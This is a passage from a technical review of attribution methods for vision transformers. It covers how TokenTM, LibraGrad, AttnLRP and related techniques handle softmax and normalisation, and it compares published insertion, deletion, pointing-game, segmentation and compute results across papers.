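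$$w_j = \frac{\lVert\tilde E_j\rVert}{\lVert E_j\rVert}\cdot\frac{\exp\!\big(\cos(E_j,\tilde E_j)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\!\big(\cos(E_k,\tilde E_k)\big)}$$

If the transformation halves a token's length, the first factor is 0.5. The second is larger for tokens that keep their direction. TokenTM multiplies these weights into the gradient-weighted attention of the generic method and adds the identity matrix:

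$$U = I + \mathbb{E}_h\!\left[(\nabla A)^+\odot (A\,W)\right], \qquad W = \mathrm{diag}(w_1,\dots,w_n)$$

The MLP processes each token separately, so its matrix is $I + W$. TokenTM starts with the lengths of the tokens that enter the first layer and multiplies them by the matrices for every attention step and MLP. It therefore partly accounts for the MLP, which rollout and TAM leave out.

Wu and colleagues added the parts one at a time on ViT-B:

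| Version | Pixel accuracy | mIoU | Negative perturbation (higher is better) | Positive perturbation (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention at the input | 52.94 | 33.42 | 44.92 | 31.95 |
| Combined over all layers | 76.30 | 58.34 | 55.25 | 16.98 |
| With token lengths | 77.50 | 59.59 | 55.03 | 16.28 |
| With lengths and directions | 78.22 | 60.29 | 55.42 | 16.18 |

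Nearly all of the improvement comes from combining the layers. The two token factors together add about 2 points of mIoU and less than a point on each perturbation test.

This small effect makes sense. The gradients in the generic method already account for the length and direction of the value vectors, so TokenTM multiplies by the length a second time. Its direction factor is also hard to justify, because it compares a token with its own earlier state, while the effect on the prediction depends on how the transformed vector changes the token that receives it.

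The direction factor has another consequence if the code follows the formula. It sums to one over the tokens, so with 197 tokens it averages about 0.005, which makes the attention part of each matrix about 200 times smaller than it would otherwise be. For two layers with small attention parts $X_1$ and $X_2$,

$$(I + X_2)(I + X_1) = I + X_2 + X_1 + X_2X_1$$

and the last term, the route through both layers, becomes much smaller relative to the others. The final map may then be close to a sum of the class token's direct attention to the patches in each layer, with little left of the longer routes that the matrix product is supposed to follow.

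In *LibraGrad*, Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) also found a mixed benefit. They removed the most important pixels first and measured how far accuracy fell; a larger fall gave a higher score. Averaged over six models, TokenTM scored 49.8 and the generic method 48.7, but each was better on three of the six. On ViT-B with ImageNet, the generic method scored slightly higher, at 58.2 to 56.8.

InFlow also combines attention with token contents. In *Explaining ViTs Using Information Flow*, Walker, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) argue that transition matrices, which describe the flow between patches, cannot explain a ViT accurately on their own. They combine the matrices with patch embeddings and define an algebra for updating the matrices when components follow one another, when a path splits and when paths join. Every residual connection in a transformer creates one split and one join. On ImageNet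 with three models, InFlow beat six other methods by up to 18% on insertion, deletion and two related tests. This comparison evaluates the framework as a whole, so it doesn't show how much the embeddings contribute.

Token contents clearly affect what a block computes. The evidence for including them as a separate factor in an attribution method is weaker, at least when the method already multiplies attention by its gradient.

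### Why softmax and normalisation break conservation

Gradient × Input scores add up to the output if scaling every input by some factor scales the output by the same factor, as in a linear layer without biases. For other functions, the sum can differ from the output. With a product of two linear terms, doubling the inputs quadruples the output, and the scores add up to twice the output. With a ratio of two linear terms, doubling the inputs leaves the output unchanged, and the scores add up to zero.

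Layer normalisation behaves much like a ratio, because it divides a token by its own standard deviation. Ali and colleagues prove that the share of relevance that survives is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of one millionth, the scores below the normalisation add up to about a millionth of the total above it. The individual scores need not be small, but the positive and negative ones almost cancel.

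Gradient × Input attributions may not add up to the output of attention, because attention multiplies value vectors by weights, and both depend on the inputs. For example, if two tokens have contents 1 and −1, and each token's attention score equals its content, the softmax gives them weights of 0.881 and 0.119, so the output is 0.881 − 0.119 = 0.762. Gradient × Input gives the tokens 1.091 and 0.091, which total 1.182. Treating the attention weights as constants gives them 0.881 and −0.119, which add up to the output.

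The two answers disagree about the second token, whose content lowered the output. The ordinary gradient gives this token a positive score because the gradient also includes the effect of changing the attention weights. Only the version with constant weights divides the output among the tokens, though neither answer is simply wrong.

### The remedies

**Constant weights and denominators.** Ali and colleagues treat both the attention weights and the denominator in layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass, then apply ordinary Gradient × Input. In code, this means stopping the gradient at those two points. They tested each change separately by adding words or graph nodes in order of relevance, much as the insertion test adds pixels:

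| Version | IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | BACE molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.646 |
| Constant attention only | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.645 |
| Constant denominator only | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.702 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.707 |

Most of the gain comes from fixing the normalisation. Fixing attention alone helps on one of these datasets and slightly hurts on the other two. The full comparison didn't use an ordinary ViT on any of its nine datasets, and the results don't transfer reliably. Mehri and colleagues found that the method did slightly worse than plain Gradient × Input on ViT-B with ImageNet (33.3 against 34.4), but better on average over seven other models (39.8 against 30.7).

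**AttnLRP.** Holding the attention weights constant ignores one way in which a patch can matter. A patch might attract attention to itself or redirect attention between other patches, and it would get no credit for doing so. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to include this. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes how it splits relevance between the attention weights and the values, then sends the attention part back through the softmax to the queries and keys. For softmax inputs $x_i$ and outputs $s_i$, the rule is

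$$R_{x_i} = x_i\Big(R_{s_i} - s_i\sum_j R_{s_j}\Big)$$

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives this rule by applying Gradient × Input to the softmax. It also shows that AttnLRP can run as Gradient × Input with changes only to the products, normalisations and activations. However, the softmax rule does not necessarily conserve relevance. Adding the same constant to every $x_i$ also leaves the attention weights unchanged but alters how the rule divides relevance among the inputs.

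In the *HiLRP* ablation, the softmax rule kept 0.29 of the relevance, while holding the attention weights constant kept 0.82. But the softmax rule locates objects better on ViT-B, so the choice depends on whether the user wants scores that add up to the prediction or a map that locates the object more accurately.

*HiLRP* treats attention weights as constants and extends the approach to models such as Swin. It sorts a model's operations into four types, each with its own rule: linear maps, products, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements of tokens. Swin's merging of neighbouring patches, for instance, is a rearrangement followed by a linear map. On five models of this kind, a simpler extension of AttnLRP made relevance fall to zero or grow several times over. The maps still located objects well, so a localisation test can miss a complete failure of conservation.

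**LibraGrad.** Mehri and colleagues apply similar corrections to any method that uses gradients. They aim for a property called FullGrad-completeness, which also counts the biases $b_i$:

$$\sum_j x_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} \;+\; \sum_i b_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_i} \;=\; f(x)$$

The first sum runs over the input values and the second over the biases. To satisfy this equation, LibraGrad holds constant the attention weights, the denominator in layer normalisation and the gating part of activations such as GELU. In models that multiply two learned branches, it halves the gradient of each. In the conference version, Mehri, Baghshah and Pilehvar (2025) explain that these changes replace the model with a linear one that gives exactly the same output for that image, whereas a standard first-order approximation would leave an unexplained constant.

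LibraGrad improves some methods substantially. On the deletion test, averaged over seven models, it raised Gradient × Input from 30.7 to 45.1 and FullGrad+, which adds up attributions from every layer, from 40.6 to 64.2. The generic method gained less, from 48.7 to 51.5 on the six models where it works. There are exceptions to the improvement, although Mehri and colleagues call it universal. On one large model, DeiT3-H, the correction lowered a version of GradCAM from 60.3 to 46.7 on segmentation.

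Their ablation removes one correction at a time from FullGrad+ on a model called EVA2-S:

| Version | Deletion test, accuracy | Segmentation, average precision |
|---|---|---|
| All corrections | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| Without the attention correction | 65.2 | 72.2 |
| Without the normalisation correction | 49.9 | 72.1 |
| Without either | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Without the activation correction | 71.6 | 79.3 |
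| Without biases | 71.5 | 79.2 |
| No corrections | 48.0 | 51.5 |

As in the text experiments, normalisation matters most. The corrections also interact. Correcting attention improves the deletion score by 6.5 points when the normalisation is also correct, but worsens it by 11.3 points when it isn't. A researcher who tested the attention correction alone could wrongly conclude that it was harmful.

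The same experiments give little support for using conservation as a measure of quality. When the sum of the scores was compared with the model's output, Ali and colleagues' method had an average error of 216, mostly because of one model, while plain Gradient × Input had an error of 8.3. Yet Ali and colleagues' method did better on deletion. LibraGrad's version of FullGrad had no measurable error, and LibraGrad's corrections usually helped, but they may help because they remove misleading gradients rather than because the scores add up to the output.

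Implementation details may also matter. LibraGrad's Gradient × Input and the method of Ali and colleagues use nearly the same rules on a standard ViT. They differ mainly in the activation correction, which had little effect in the ablation, yet they scored 40.5 and 33.2 respectively on ViT-L.

**Positional LRP.** The tokens that enter the first layer contain position embeddings as well as image patches, so assigning relevance only to pixels loses the share that belongs to positions. A 2025 version of LRP by Bakish and colleagues also assigns relevance to positions. In tests by Buratti and colleagues on ViT-Base, it scored 0.614 in the pointing game, against 0.484 for AttnLRP and 0.582 for the method of Ali and colleagues. That is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of positional attribution. It also isn't obvious how a heatmap should show that a patch mattered because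 of its location rather than its content.

**DAVE.** Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, start from the same idea as LibraGrad. They write a layer, apart from its bias, as a linear operation $L(X)$ that depends on the input, and split its derivative into two parts:

$$D_X F = L(X) + \big(D_X L(X)(\cdot)\big)X$$

DAVE separates what a layer does to a given input from how the layer's operation would change if that input changed, and keeps only the first part. In a ViT, this again means treating the attention weights, normalisation denominators and activation gates as constants.

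DAVE then averages the result over 50 copies of the image, each rotated by up to 20 degrees and given some random noise. It rotates each result back before averaging. This suppresses the grid patterns that patches often leave in pixel-level maps.

On the Grid Pointing Game, a localisation test, DAVE scored 60.2% on ViT-B, against 58.4% for AttnLRP, the next best method. Its lead on DeiT III was much larger, at 65.8% to 53.8%. On another localisation test, which measures the share of the attribution inside the object's box, Transformer Attribution scored higher than DAVE on ViT-B, at 80.8% to 78.6%.

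Wróbel and colleagues illustrate the effect of each step with example images, but their main comparison has no scores for the corrected gradient without averaging and doesn't include LibraGrad, so the gain could come from either step. If a model does rely on where the patch boundaries fall, averaging may also hide this by removing grid patterns.

### Which layers to count

Even with good rules inside each block, a method still has to specify which blocks to include. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, attribute the poor results of some attention-based methods on ViTs to how those methods combine information across layers. They propose PLUS, which improves this step, and SkipPLUS, which also leaves out the first few layers because they tend to be noisy.

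The LibraGrad results suggest that this choice can matter as much as the gradient rules. FullGrad+ differs from Gradient × Input by adding the attributions from every layer and the biases, and the ablation found that the biases made almost no difference. The average deletion scores for the seven models therefore give a rough comparison of the two choices:

| Gradients | Input only | All layers added up |
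|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.7 | 40.6 |
| Corrected | 45.1 | 64.2 |

Adding up the layers gains 9.9 points with ordinary gradients and 19.1 with corrected ones, so the two changes together gain more than the sum of their separate effects.

Wu and colleagues always started from the input and added later layers when they tested TokenTM, so they never tested the advice to skip early layers. TokenTM's mIoU rose from 42.99 with the first three layers to 51.11 with the first nine and 60.29 with all twelve. The largest gain came from the last three layers, which fits Chefer and colleagues' finding that the last layer alone gives most of Transformer Attribution's performance. This gain is also consistent with TAM's better results without the layers nearest the input.

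### An experiment that would separate the choices

Most of these methods change several things at once, and their developers test them on different models with different scores. A clearer experiment would use one model, such as ViT-B/16, one set of images and the same insertion and deletion tests throughout. It could start from the generic method and change one choice at a time:

- give the heads equal totals, or let their gradients set their weights
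- give the residual connection half of each layer, or measure its share from the block's update
- leave out the token lengths, or include them
- let gradients pass through the normalisation denominators, or hold these constant
- let gradients pass through the attention weights, or hold these constant

Changing one choice at a time would show its effect only on the starting method. The experiment should also include all 32 combinations, because LibraGrad's ablation shows that the effect of one choice can reverse when another changes. With 5,000 images and 100 steps each for insertion and deletion, this would take 32 million runs of the model, or about a day at the speed Walker and colleagues report for MDA. Researchers could then repeat the best few combinations with different sets of layers.

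Any adjustable settings should be chosen on separate images, which would avoid the problem with GradSkip's tuning. Some runs should also be repeated, because TAM's ablation suggests that a gain of a few tenths of a point could be noise.

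## How the methods rank and what they cost in published comparisons

Without such an experiment, the rankings have to come from the papers that introduced the methods. Five of these papers give insertion and deletion scores for ViT-B/16. Yuan and colleagues introduced TAM, Xie and colleagues ViT-CX, Englebert and colleagues TIS, Walker and colleagues MDA, and Buratti and colleagues GradSkip. None of the five papers tests Transformer Attribution, TAM, ViT-CX, MUTEX and MDA together, and their tables use different names for the same methods:

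| Method | Yuan and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Englebert and colleagues | Walker and colleagues | Buratti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | attribution | CGW1 | Chefer1 | T-Attr | Chefer1 |
| Generic method | – | CGW2 | Chefer2 | – | – |
| TAM | Ours | TAM | TAM | T-Attn | TAM |
| Bidirectional Attention | – | – | BT-H, BT-T | Bi-Attn | – |

Some names also mean different things in different papers. Englebert and colleagues apply integrated gradients to pixels, while the method Walker and colleagues call "IG" averages gradients of attention weights, as TAM does. Walker and colleagues also call their segmentation test a "pointing game", although it compares whole maps with outlines.

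### Insertion minus deletion

These are the scores on ViT-B/16, computed from the separate insertion and deletion scores where necessary. Englebert et al. and Buratti et al. both tried several fills, and their rows give the results for the mean colour.

| Source | Transformer Attribution | TAM | ViT-CX | TIS | MUTEX | MDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.458 | 0.488 | – | – | – | – |
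| Xie and colleagues | 0.341 | 0.376 | 0.459 | – | – | – |
| Englebert and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.42 | – | – |
| Walker and colleagues | 0.508 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.565 | – | 0.624 |
| Buratti and colleagues | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.43 | – |

Every new method ranks first in its own paper, including GradSkip (0.45). The scores are comparable only within a row. Transformer Attribution's score varies from 0.28 to 0.508 between papers, which is more than the gap between the best and worst methods in any one row. MUTEX's score of 0.43 therefore doesn't show that it is worse than MDA (0.624), or even TAM (0.488).

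TAM's score in its own paper is for the full chain, and stopping at layer 4 raises it to 0.505. TAM leads Transformer Attribution by 0.030 in that paper, by 0.035 in the ViT-CX paper and by 0.012 in the MDA paper. The last two results are stronger evidence because neither paper's research group developed either method.

ViT-CX changes places more. It beat TAM by 0.083 in its own paper, but on ViT-B/16 it came last of the eight methods that Walker and colleagues tested. On their other two models it beat both TAM and Transformer Attribution:

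| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-tiny | ViT-B/16, MAS | ViT-B/32, MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 0.508 | 0.576 | 0.502 | 0.307 | 0.292 |
| TAM | 0.520 | 0.576 | 0.513 | 0.284 | 0.151 |
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.605 | 0.563 | 0.174 | 0.226 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.671 | 0.557 | 0.230 | 0.273 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.708 | 0.617 | 0.497 | 0.616 |

The ViT-tiny result depends on a single score, the deletion score of ViT-CX, which falls from 0.236 on ViT-B/16 to 0.155. If that deletion score had instead risen by 0.01, as the other methods' did, ViT-CX would have scored 0.473 and come last again. The ViT-B/32 result does not depend on a single score, so ViT-CX may suit some models better than others.

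The two right-hand columns use magnitude aligned scoring (MAS), which also accounts for the size of the attribution scores. Transformer Attribution beats TAM under MAS on both models, and on ViT-tiny as well. TIS drops from second place on ViT-B/16 to seventh of eight. Englebert and colleagues describe its maps as covering the whole object with varying intensity, and MAS penalises maps that spread their scores widely. MDA has its largest lead under MAS, but it sets its magnitudes to suit that test.

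The methods are much closer on positive and negative perturbation. On ViT-B/32, Walker and colleagues report positive scores of 0.140 for Transformer Attribution, 0.140 for TAM and 0.143 for ViT-CX, and negative scores of 0.708, 0.714 and 0.708 in the same order. These differences are too small for a ranking of the three methods on this test to mean much.

### The pointing game

Two groups ran the pointing game on ViT-B/16, and these are the percentages of hits:

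| Method | Xie and colleagues | Englebert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 77.1 | 76.8 |
| TAM | 77.9 | 73.7 |
| RISE | 73.3 | 75.3 |
| ViT-CX | 86.4 | 70.0 |
| Rollout | 60.9 | 12.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.6 | 63.3 |

The two papers agree closely on Transformer Attribution and fairly well on RISE and TAM, but ViT-CX ranks first in one and scores 16 points lower in the other, below RISE. Englebert and colleagues left out images whose box covered more than half the picture, leaving 2,108 images. The standard error of a score near 70% is then about one point, so the choice of images can't plausibly explain the drop.

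The scores for rollout and integrated gradients each differ by about 50 points between the two tests, in opposite directions. If one test were harder, most methods' scores would move the same way, so the cause must be specific to particular methods, such as their code or how they respond to a particular set of model weights.

The GradSkip paper reports scores of 86.8% for GradSkip and 86.1% for MUTEX. This 0.7-point difference is smaller than the standard error of either score if the test used about the same number of images. On DeiT-Base, MUTEX scored higher, with 83.7% to GradSkip's 83.1%.

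### Segmentation

Segmentation results for TAM and Transformer Attribution are also mixed. In the TAM paper, TAM with the full chain has a higher mIoU than Transformer Attribution on ViT-B/16 (58.54 against 55.70) but lower pixel accuracy and mAP. With early stopping, TAM scores higher on all three. On DeiT-Base, even the early-stopped version is 4 points lower on pixel accuracy and very slightly lower on mAP, though it is 1 point higher on mIoU.

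The cut-off for counting a pixel as part of the object matters a great deal here. For rollout and Transformer Attribution, the mAP scores in the TAM paper are the same to two decimals as those of Chefer and colleagues, 84.76 and 86.03. Since mAP needs no cut-off, this suggests that the underlying maps were the same or nearly so. But the mIoU scores differ:

| Method | mIoU, Chefer and colleagues | mIoU, Yuan and colleagues |
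|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 46.37 | 38.16 |
| Rollout | 55.42 | 57.17 |
| Transformer Attribution | 61.95 | 55.70 |

Transformer Attribution scores 6.5 points above rollout when the cut-off is the mean of the map, but 1.5 points below it with the cut-off used by Yuan and colleagues, which they describe as 30% of the maximum. The full TAM chain scores higher than Transformer Attribution did with Yuan and colleagues' cut-off, but not higher than Transformer Attribution did with the mean, so part of TAM's lead may come from the cut-off.

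Yuan and colleagues found a much larger gap when they used the maps to outline objects in PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 classes. On the validation images, TAM reached an mIoU of 49.58 and Transformer Attribution reached 31.92. This test also needs a cut-off to separate objects from the background, and a cut-off that suits TAM better could widen the gap.

On ViT-B/32, with the mean as the cut-off for every method except MDA, Walker and colleagues found the opposite order:

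| Method | mAP | Intersection over union | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 0.758 | 0.648 | 0.459 |
| TAM | 0.705 | 0.594 | 0.465 |
| ViT-CX | 0.678 | 0.535 | 0.428 |
| TIS | 0.705 | 0.586 | 0.460 |
| MDA | 0.796 | 0.702 | 0.487 |

Transformer Attribution clearly beats TAM on mAP and intersection over union, although the two tie on insertion minus deletion for the same model. ViT-CX, which beat both on insertion minus deletion, is last on all three measures here. Finding the outline of an object and finding the pixels that change the prediction are different tasks, so no single ranking covers both.

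Buratti and colleagues report the only segmentation result for MUTEX in these papers. They used SegFormer, a transformer that assigns a class to every pixel. On ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes, GradSkip had the highest mIoU, at 0.371. MUTEX had 0.241, TAM 0.228, Transformer Attribution 0.147, ViT-CX 0.103 and TIS 0.083.

These scores are hard to interpret. SegFormer has no class token, while TAM and Transformer Attribution take their maps from the class token's row, so both methods needed changes, which the description of the experiment leaves out. The cut-off is also unclear. Buratti and colleagues write in one place that they kept the most relevant 75% of pixels, and in another that they kept pixels with a score above 0.75. On a map with a few strong peaks, the first rule would keep most of the image and the second only a small part.

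### Numbers that recur between tables

The GradSkip paper's agreement with several results that Englebert and colleagues published in 2023 is probably not independent confirmation. All twelve of its ImageNet scores for insertion minus deletion with TIS and ViT-CX (two models and three fills) match theirs. All ten of its pointing-game scores for TIS, ViT-CX, TAM, Transformer Attribution and RISE also match, to three decimals.

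Buratti and colleagues write that they tuned and evaluated every baseline themselves, on a random set of 5,000 images. But a new run would be unlikely to reproduce this many of the earlier paper's scores exactly, so the numbers more likely come from that paper.

Some scores may also belong to the wrong model. For TAM, Transformer Attribution and RISE, the GradSkip paper gives the same ImageNet scores for ViT-Base as for DeiT-Base, and these match what Englebert and colleagues reported for DeiT-Base. On ViT-Base, Englebert and colleagues reported 0.28 for both TAM and Transformer Attribution. The GradSkip paper's scores of 0.29 for Transformer Attribution and 0.27 for TAM are therefore weak evidence that Transformer Attribution does better on ViT-B/16. The paper also gives identical scores on the two models for Finer-CAM, a variant of GradCAM.

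The same table includes the Faithfulness Violation Test, which counts how often the relevance assigned to a feature contradicts its effect on the prediction. For seven of the ten baselines, including MUTEX, the ImageNet score is exactly 0.01 higher on DeiT-Base than on ViT-Base with all three fills. Separate measurements on two models would rarely differ by the same amount in all 21 comparisons. Until Buratti and colleagues release their code, the ImageNet part of this table is weak evidence for how the older methods rank.

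The ViT-CX scores in the TIS paper are inconsistent. On ViT-Base with mean-colour fill, ViT-CX has an insertion score of 0.51 and a deletion score of 0.20, a difference of 0.31, but the table lists 0.28. With random fill, the difference is 0.21, but the table lists 0.35. Several of the insertion and deletion scores match those for ViT-CX on DeiT-Base, and others match TAM's on ViT-Base, so a copying error is likely. TIS scores higher than ViT-CX whichever numbers are right, but the order of ViT-CX, TAM and Transformer Attribution depends on which are right.

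The BloodMNIST results are better evidence about MUTEX, because Englebert and colleagues did not use that dataset, so the scores can't have come from their paper. On ViT-Base with mean-colour fill, MUTEX scored 0.46 on insertion minus deletion, TIS 0.44, Transformer Attribution 0.21, ViT-CX 0.18 and TAM 0.16. With random fill, MUTEX and TIS tied at 0.38. MUTEX was therefore about as good as TIS and much better than the other three.

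This comparison isn't independent either. Marchetti and colleagues all worked on GradSkip too, so they had a reason to present MUTEX as a strong baseline but not as the winner.

### Why the papers disagree

**Fill.** Much of the difference between papers comes from what replaces the missing pixels. The mean-colour scores of Englebert and colleagues are far below those of Walker and colleagues, who started insertion from a blurred image and used black for deletion. Englebert and colleagues also published scores for blurred and black fills, so it is possible to put together the same combination from their tables:

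| Method | Englebert and colleagues, mean colour | Englebert and colleagues, blur and black | Walker and colleagues, blur and black |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.565 |
| Bidirectional Attention | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.542 |
| TAM | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.520 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.508 |

When the fills match, the two papers rank the methods in the same order, and their scores differ by at most 0.05. Yuan and colleagues report 0.488 for TAM and 0.458 for Transformer Attribution, which are also close to 0.47.

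The fill can also change how the methods rank. When Englebert and colleagues used blur for both tests on ViT-Base, integrated gradients on pixels had the best score, 0.38 against 0.28 for TIS. With the mean colour it scored 0.11, the second lowest. It marks many isolated pixels across the image, and a blurred background may supply the rest of the object, which a plain one does not.

**Model weights.** ViT-B/16 and DeiT-Base are architectures, and each has several sets of trained weights. TAM's insertion score on DeiT-Base is 0.37 in its own paper, between 0.46 and 0.59 in the TIS paper, depending on the fill, and 0.747 in the ViT-CX paper, which used a version trained with the help of another network. Equally accurate versions of a model can assign different probabilities to the same class, which changes every score that uses the class probability.

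Even with matching fills, the MDA paper reports higher insertion and deletion scores than the TIS paper. For TAM, insertion is 0.748 in the MDA paper and 0.61 in the TIS paper, while deletion is 0.228 and 0.14. More confident predictions may explain the difference, since they would raise both scores. Rescaling each curve by the probability for the whole image would also raise both, and the MDA paper describes curves that run from 0 to 1. Subtracting deletion from insertion cancels most of the effect.

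A model's weights can also affect how the methods rank. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli found that two ViT-B/16 models trained with different optimisers had opposite patterns in their patch tokens. This matters more for ViT-CX, which makes its masks from those tokens, than for RISE, which uses random masks.

Englebert and colleagues ran the ViT-CX code that Xie and colleagues released. The ViT-CX paper and the published example take the embeddings from opposite sides of the last attention module. If the two groups used different versions, that could explain some of the 16-point gap in the pointing game, but neither paper tests this.

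Even rollout, which has very few settings, gets different scores in different papers. Yuan and colleagues report 0.429 for insertion minus deletion, and Xie and colleagues report 0.266. The blur-and-black combination from the TIS paper gives 0.27. Taking the maximum over the heads instead of the mean, or discarding small weights, could cause a gap of this size, so readers need to know these settings as well as the name "rollout".

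In the MDA paper, Walker and colleagues used the recommended settings for every baseline and acknowledge that careful tuning might improve the other methods. For TAM, the recommended setting is unclear, because early stopping is the default in one library but not in another. Early stopping adds 0.016 to TAM's score in the TAM paper, more than TAM's lead over Transformer Attribution in the MDA paper.

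The choice of images and the step size probably matter least. Xie et al. and Englebert et al. each drew 5,000 validation images at random, while Walker et al. took five from each of the 1,000 classes. If a method's score had a standard deviation of 0.3 between images, the average over 5,000 would have a standard error of about 0.004. Englebert et al. and Walker et al. both used 224 steps, so step size can't explain the differences between their results.

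### Time and compute

Walker and colleagues timed each method on 100 images, using a server with four NVIDIA A40 graphics processors. Buratti and colleagues counted the billions of arithmetic operations (GFLOPs) needed to produce one map on ViT-Base. A forward run of ViT-B/16 takes about 35 GFLOPs, so dividing by 35 gives the equivalent number of forward runs. The GradSkip paper leaves out MDA, so the table uses the roughly 5,100 runs that MDA's search needs.

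| Method | Seconds, ViT-B/16 | Seconds, ViT-B/32 | GFLOPs, ViT-B/16 | Equivalent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Attribution | 0.049 | 0.049 | 378 | 11 |
| MUTEX | – | – | 1,003 | 29 |
| TAM | 0.225 | 0.143 | 2,204 | 63 |
| ViT-CX | 0.519 | 0.609 | 4,919 | 140 |
| TIS | 1.104 | 0.359 | 17,809 | 510 |
| MDA | 13.344 | 1.130 | about 180,000 | 5,100 |

These counts fit the algorithms. TAM computes gradients at 20 points, each requiring a forward run and a backward pass that takes about twice as much computation, so the total is equivalent to about 60 forward runs. With its noise correction, ViT-CX needs two runs for each mask, so 140 runs correspond to about 70 masks. TIS runs the model 1,024 times with half the tokens. By the same reasoning, MUTEX can't have used more than about 29 masks, unless it also drops tokens. That is very few, given that it matched TIS on BloodMNIST.

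Running time isn't proportional to GFLOPs. Transformer Attribution takes 0.048 seconds on ViT-tiny and 0.049 on ViT-B/16, although ViT-tiny needs far less arithmetic, so most of the time must be overhead. ViT-CX is slower on ViT-B/32 than on ViT-B/16, even though ViT-B/32 has only a quarter as many patches. Clustering the masks takes time on any model, and ViT-B/32 may also leave more masks after clustering. MUTEX builds and analyses a network, which may take longer than its GFLOPs indicate, and none of these papers reports MUTEX's time in seconds.

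*Benchmarking Explainable AI Methods for Vision Transformer-based Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis* (Cascone, Campiglia and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of how much the implementation matters. It compared attribution methods on retinal images and found both attention rollout and Score-CAM too slow for interactive use. Score-CAM runs the model once for every mask, but rollout needs only one run and a few matrix products, so an efficient version should be fast.

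For a single image, even MDA's 13 seconds may be acceptable. For the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, Transformer Attribution would take about 40 minutes, TAM 3 hours, ViT-CX 7 hours and MDA nearly 8 days. TAM takes about 4.6 times as long as Transformer Attribution, and its gain of 0.012 in the MDA paper will often not justify the extra time. MDA takes 12 times as long as TIS for a gain of 0.059, measured with the same fills that MDA's search uses.

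GradSkip needs only 69 GFLOPs, about as much compute as two runs of the model, and its paper reports better scores than MUTEX. If independent tests confirm this, it would remove the main reason to spend compute on masks. However, GradSkip was tuned on the same images used to score it, and the baselines in the same table have the problems described above.

### Which orderings hold up

The most reliable ranking is by compute on ViT-B/16, where running time and GFLOPs give the same order, from least to most: Transformer Attribution, TAM, ViT-CX, TIS, MDA. MUTEX falls between Transformer Attribution and TAM in GFLOPs. On ViT-B/32 and ViT-tiny, TIS is faster than ViT-CX.

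Two results hold up fairly well on insertion minus deletion. TIS beats TAM and Transformer Attribution in both papers that measured them separately, on every model and with every fill tested. TAM is level with Transformer Attribution or slightly ahead on ViT-B/16 in the four papers with usable numbers. The papers disagree about DeiT-Base, where Englebert and colleagues found Transformer Attribution ahead by 0.01 to 0.03 with all four fills, while Yuan and colleagues and Xie and colleagues found TAM ahead.

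TIS also beats ViT-CX in most tests, except on ViT-tiny, where the result is doubtful. It is still unclear whether ViT-CX beats the attention-based methods. MDA scores highest on all three models in its own paper, but Schinagl and colleagues later found that TIS beat it when they used other tests and fills.

None of the papers compared here tests MUTEX against MDA. The two methods' leads over TIS, 0.059 for MDA in one paper and 0.01 for MUTEX in another, don't show that MDA is better, because MDA's lead depends on fills that MDA optimised for and MUTEX's is over a TIS score that probably comes from an earlier experiment.

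### What a neutral rerun would need

A useful comparison would run all five methods, plus TIS, on the same model weights and the same published list of images. It would need more than one model, because ViT-CX's rank changes between ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32. It should test TAM with and without early stopping, and ViT-CX with embeddings from both sides of the last attention module. Any remaining settings should be tuned on separate images. Ideally, each method's developers would check its configuration before anyone sees the results.

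The insertion and deletion scores should use several fills and appear separately, so that readers can combine them as the table above does. At least one of MDA's scores should use fills that its search did not use. The code should also save every method's score on each image, because comparing two methods image by image is more precise than comparing their averages. If the per-image differences had a standard deviation of 0.2, 5,000 images would be enough to detect a true lead of 0.012.

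Combining the tests into one overall ranking would hide important disagreements between them. In *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers*, Stassin, Corduant and colleagues (2023) applied many attribution methods and tests to ViT-B/16. They found that tests of the same property hardly agreed on the ranking, and they argue against averaging such tests. They also found that the faithfulness tests barely separated the methods. Three of the four researchers had worked on TIS, but these findings don't favour any method. Cascone and colleagues likewise found that a method's ability to locate the right region was partly independent of its reliability.

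The whole comparison is practical to run, taking a little over two days for each model of this size. At the speed Walker and colleagues report, making the MDA maps for 5,000 images would take 18.5 hours. The other four methods would add less than two hours if MUTEX is no slower than ViT-CX. Scoring all five methods on insertion and deletion with four fills and 224 steps would take about 45 million runs of the model, or 33 hours.

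## Whether the scores show what the model relies on

Insertion, deletion and similar tests need no human labels, so researchers can run them on any images and any classifier. They also measure the model's own response, such as whether removing a patch changes the class probability, rather than a person's view of which patches matter.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) explain the reasoning behind such tests in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. Only the network itself fully accounts for its behaviour, but it is too complex to understand, so an explanation has to be a simpler approximation of its causal structure. Changing the input and observing the output is a reasonable way to estimate that structure, but only if the output changes because information is missing, which is often doubtful.

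### Removed pixels make unfamiliar images

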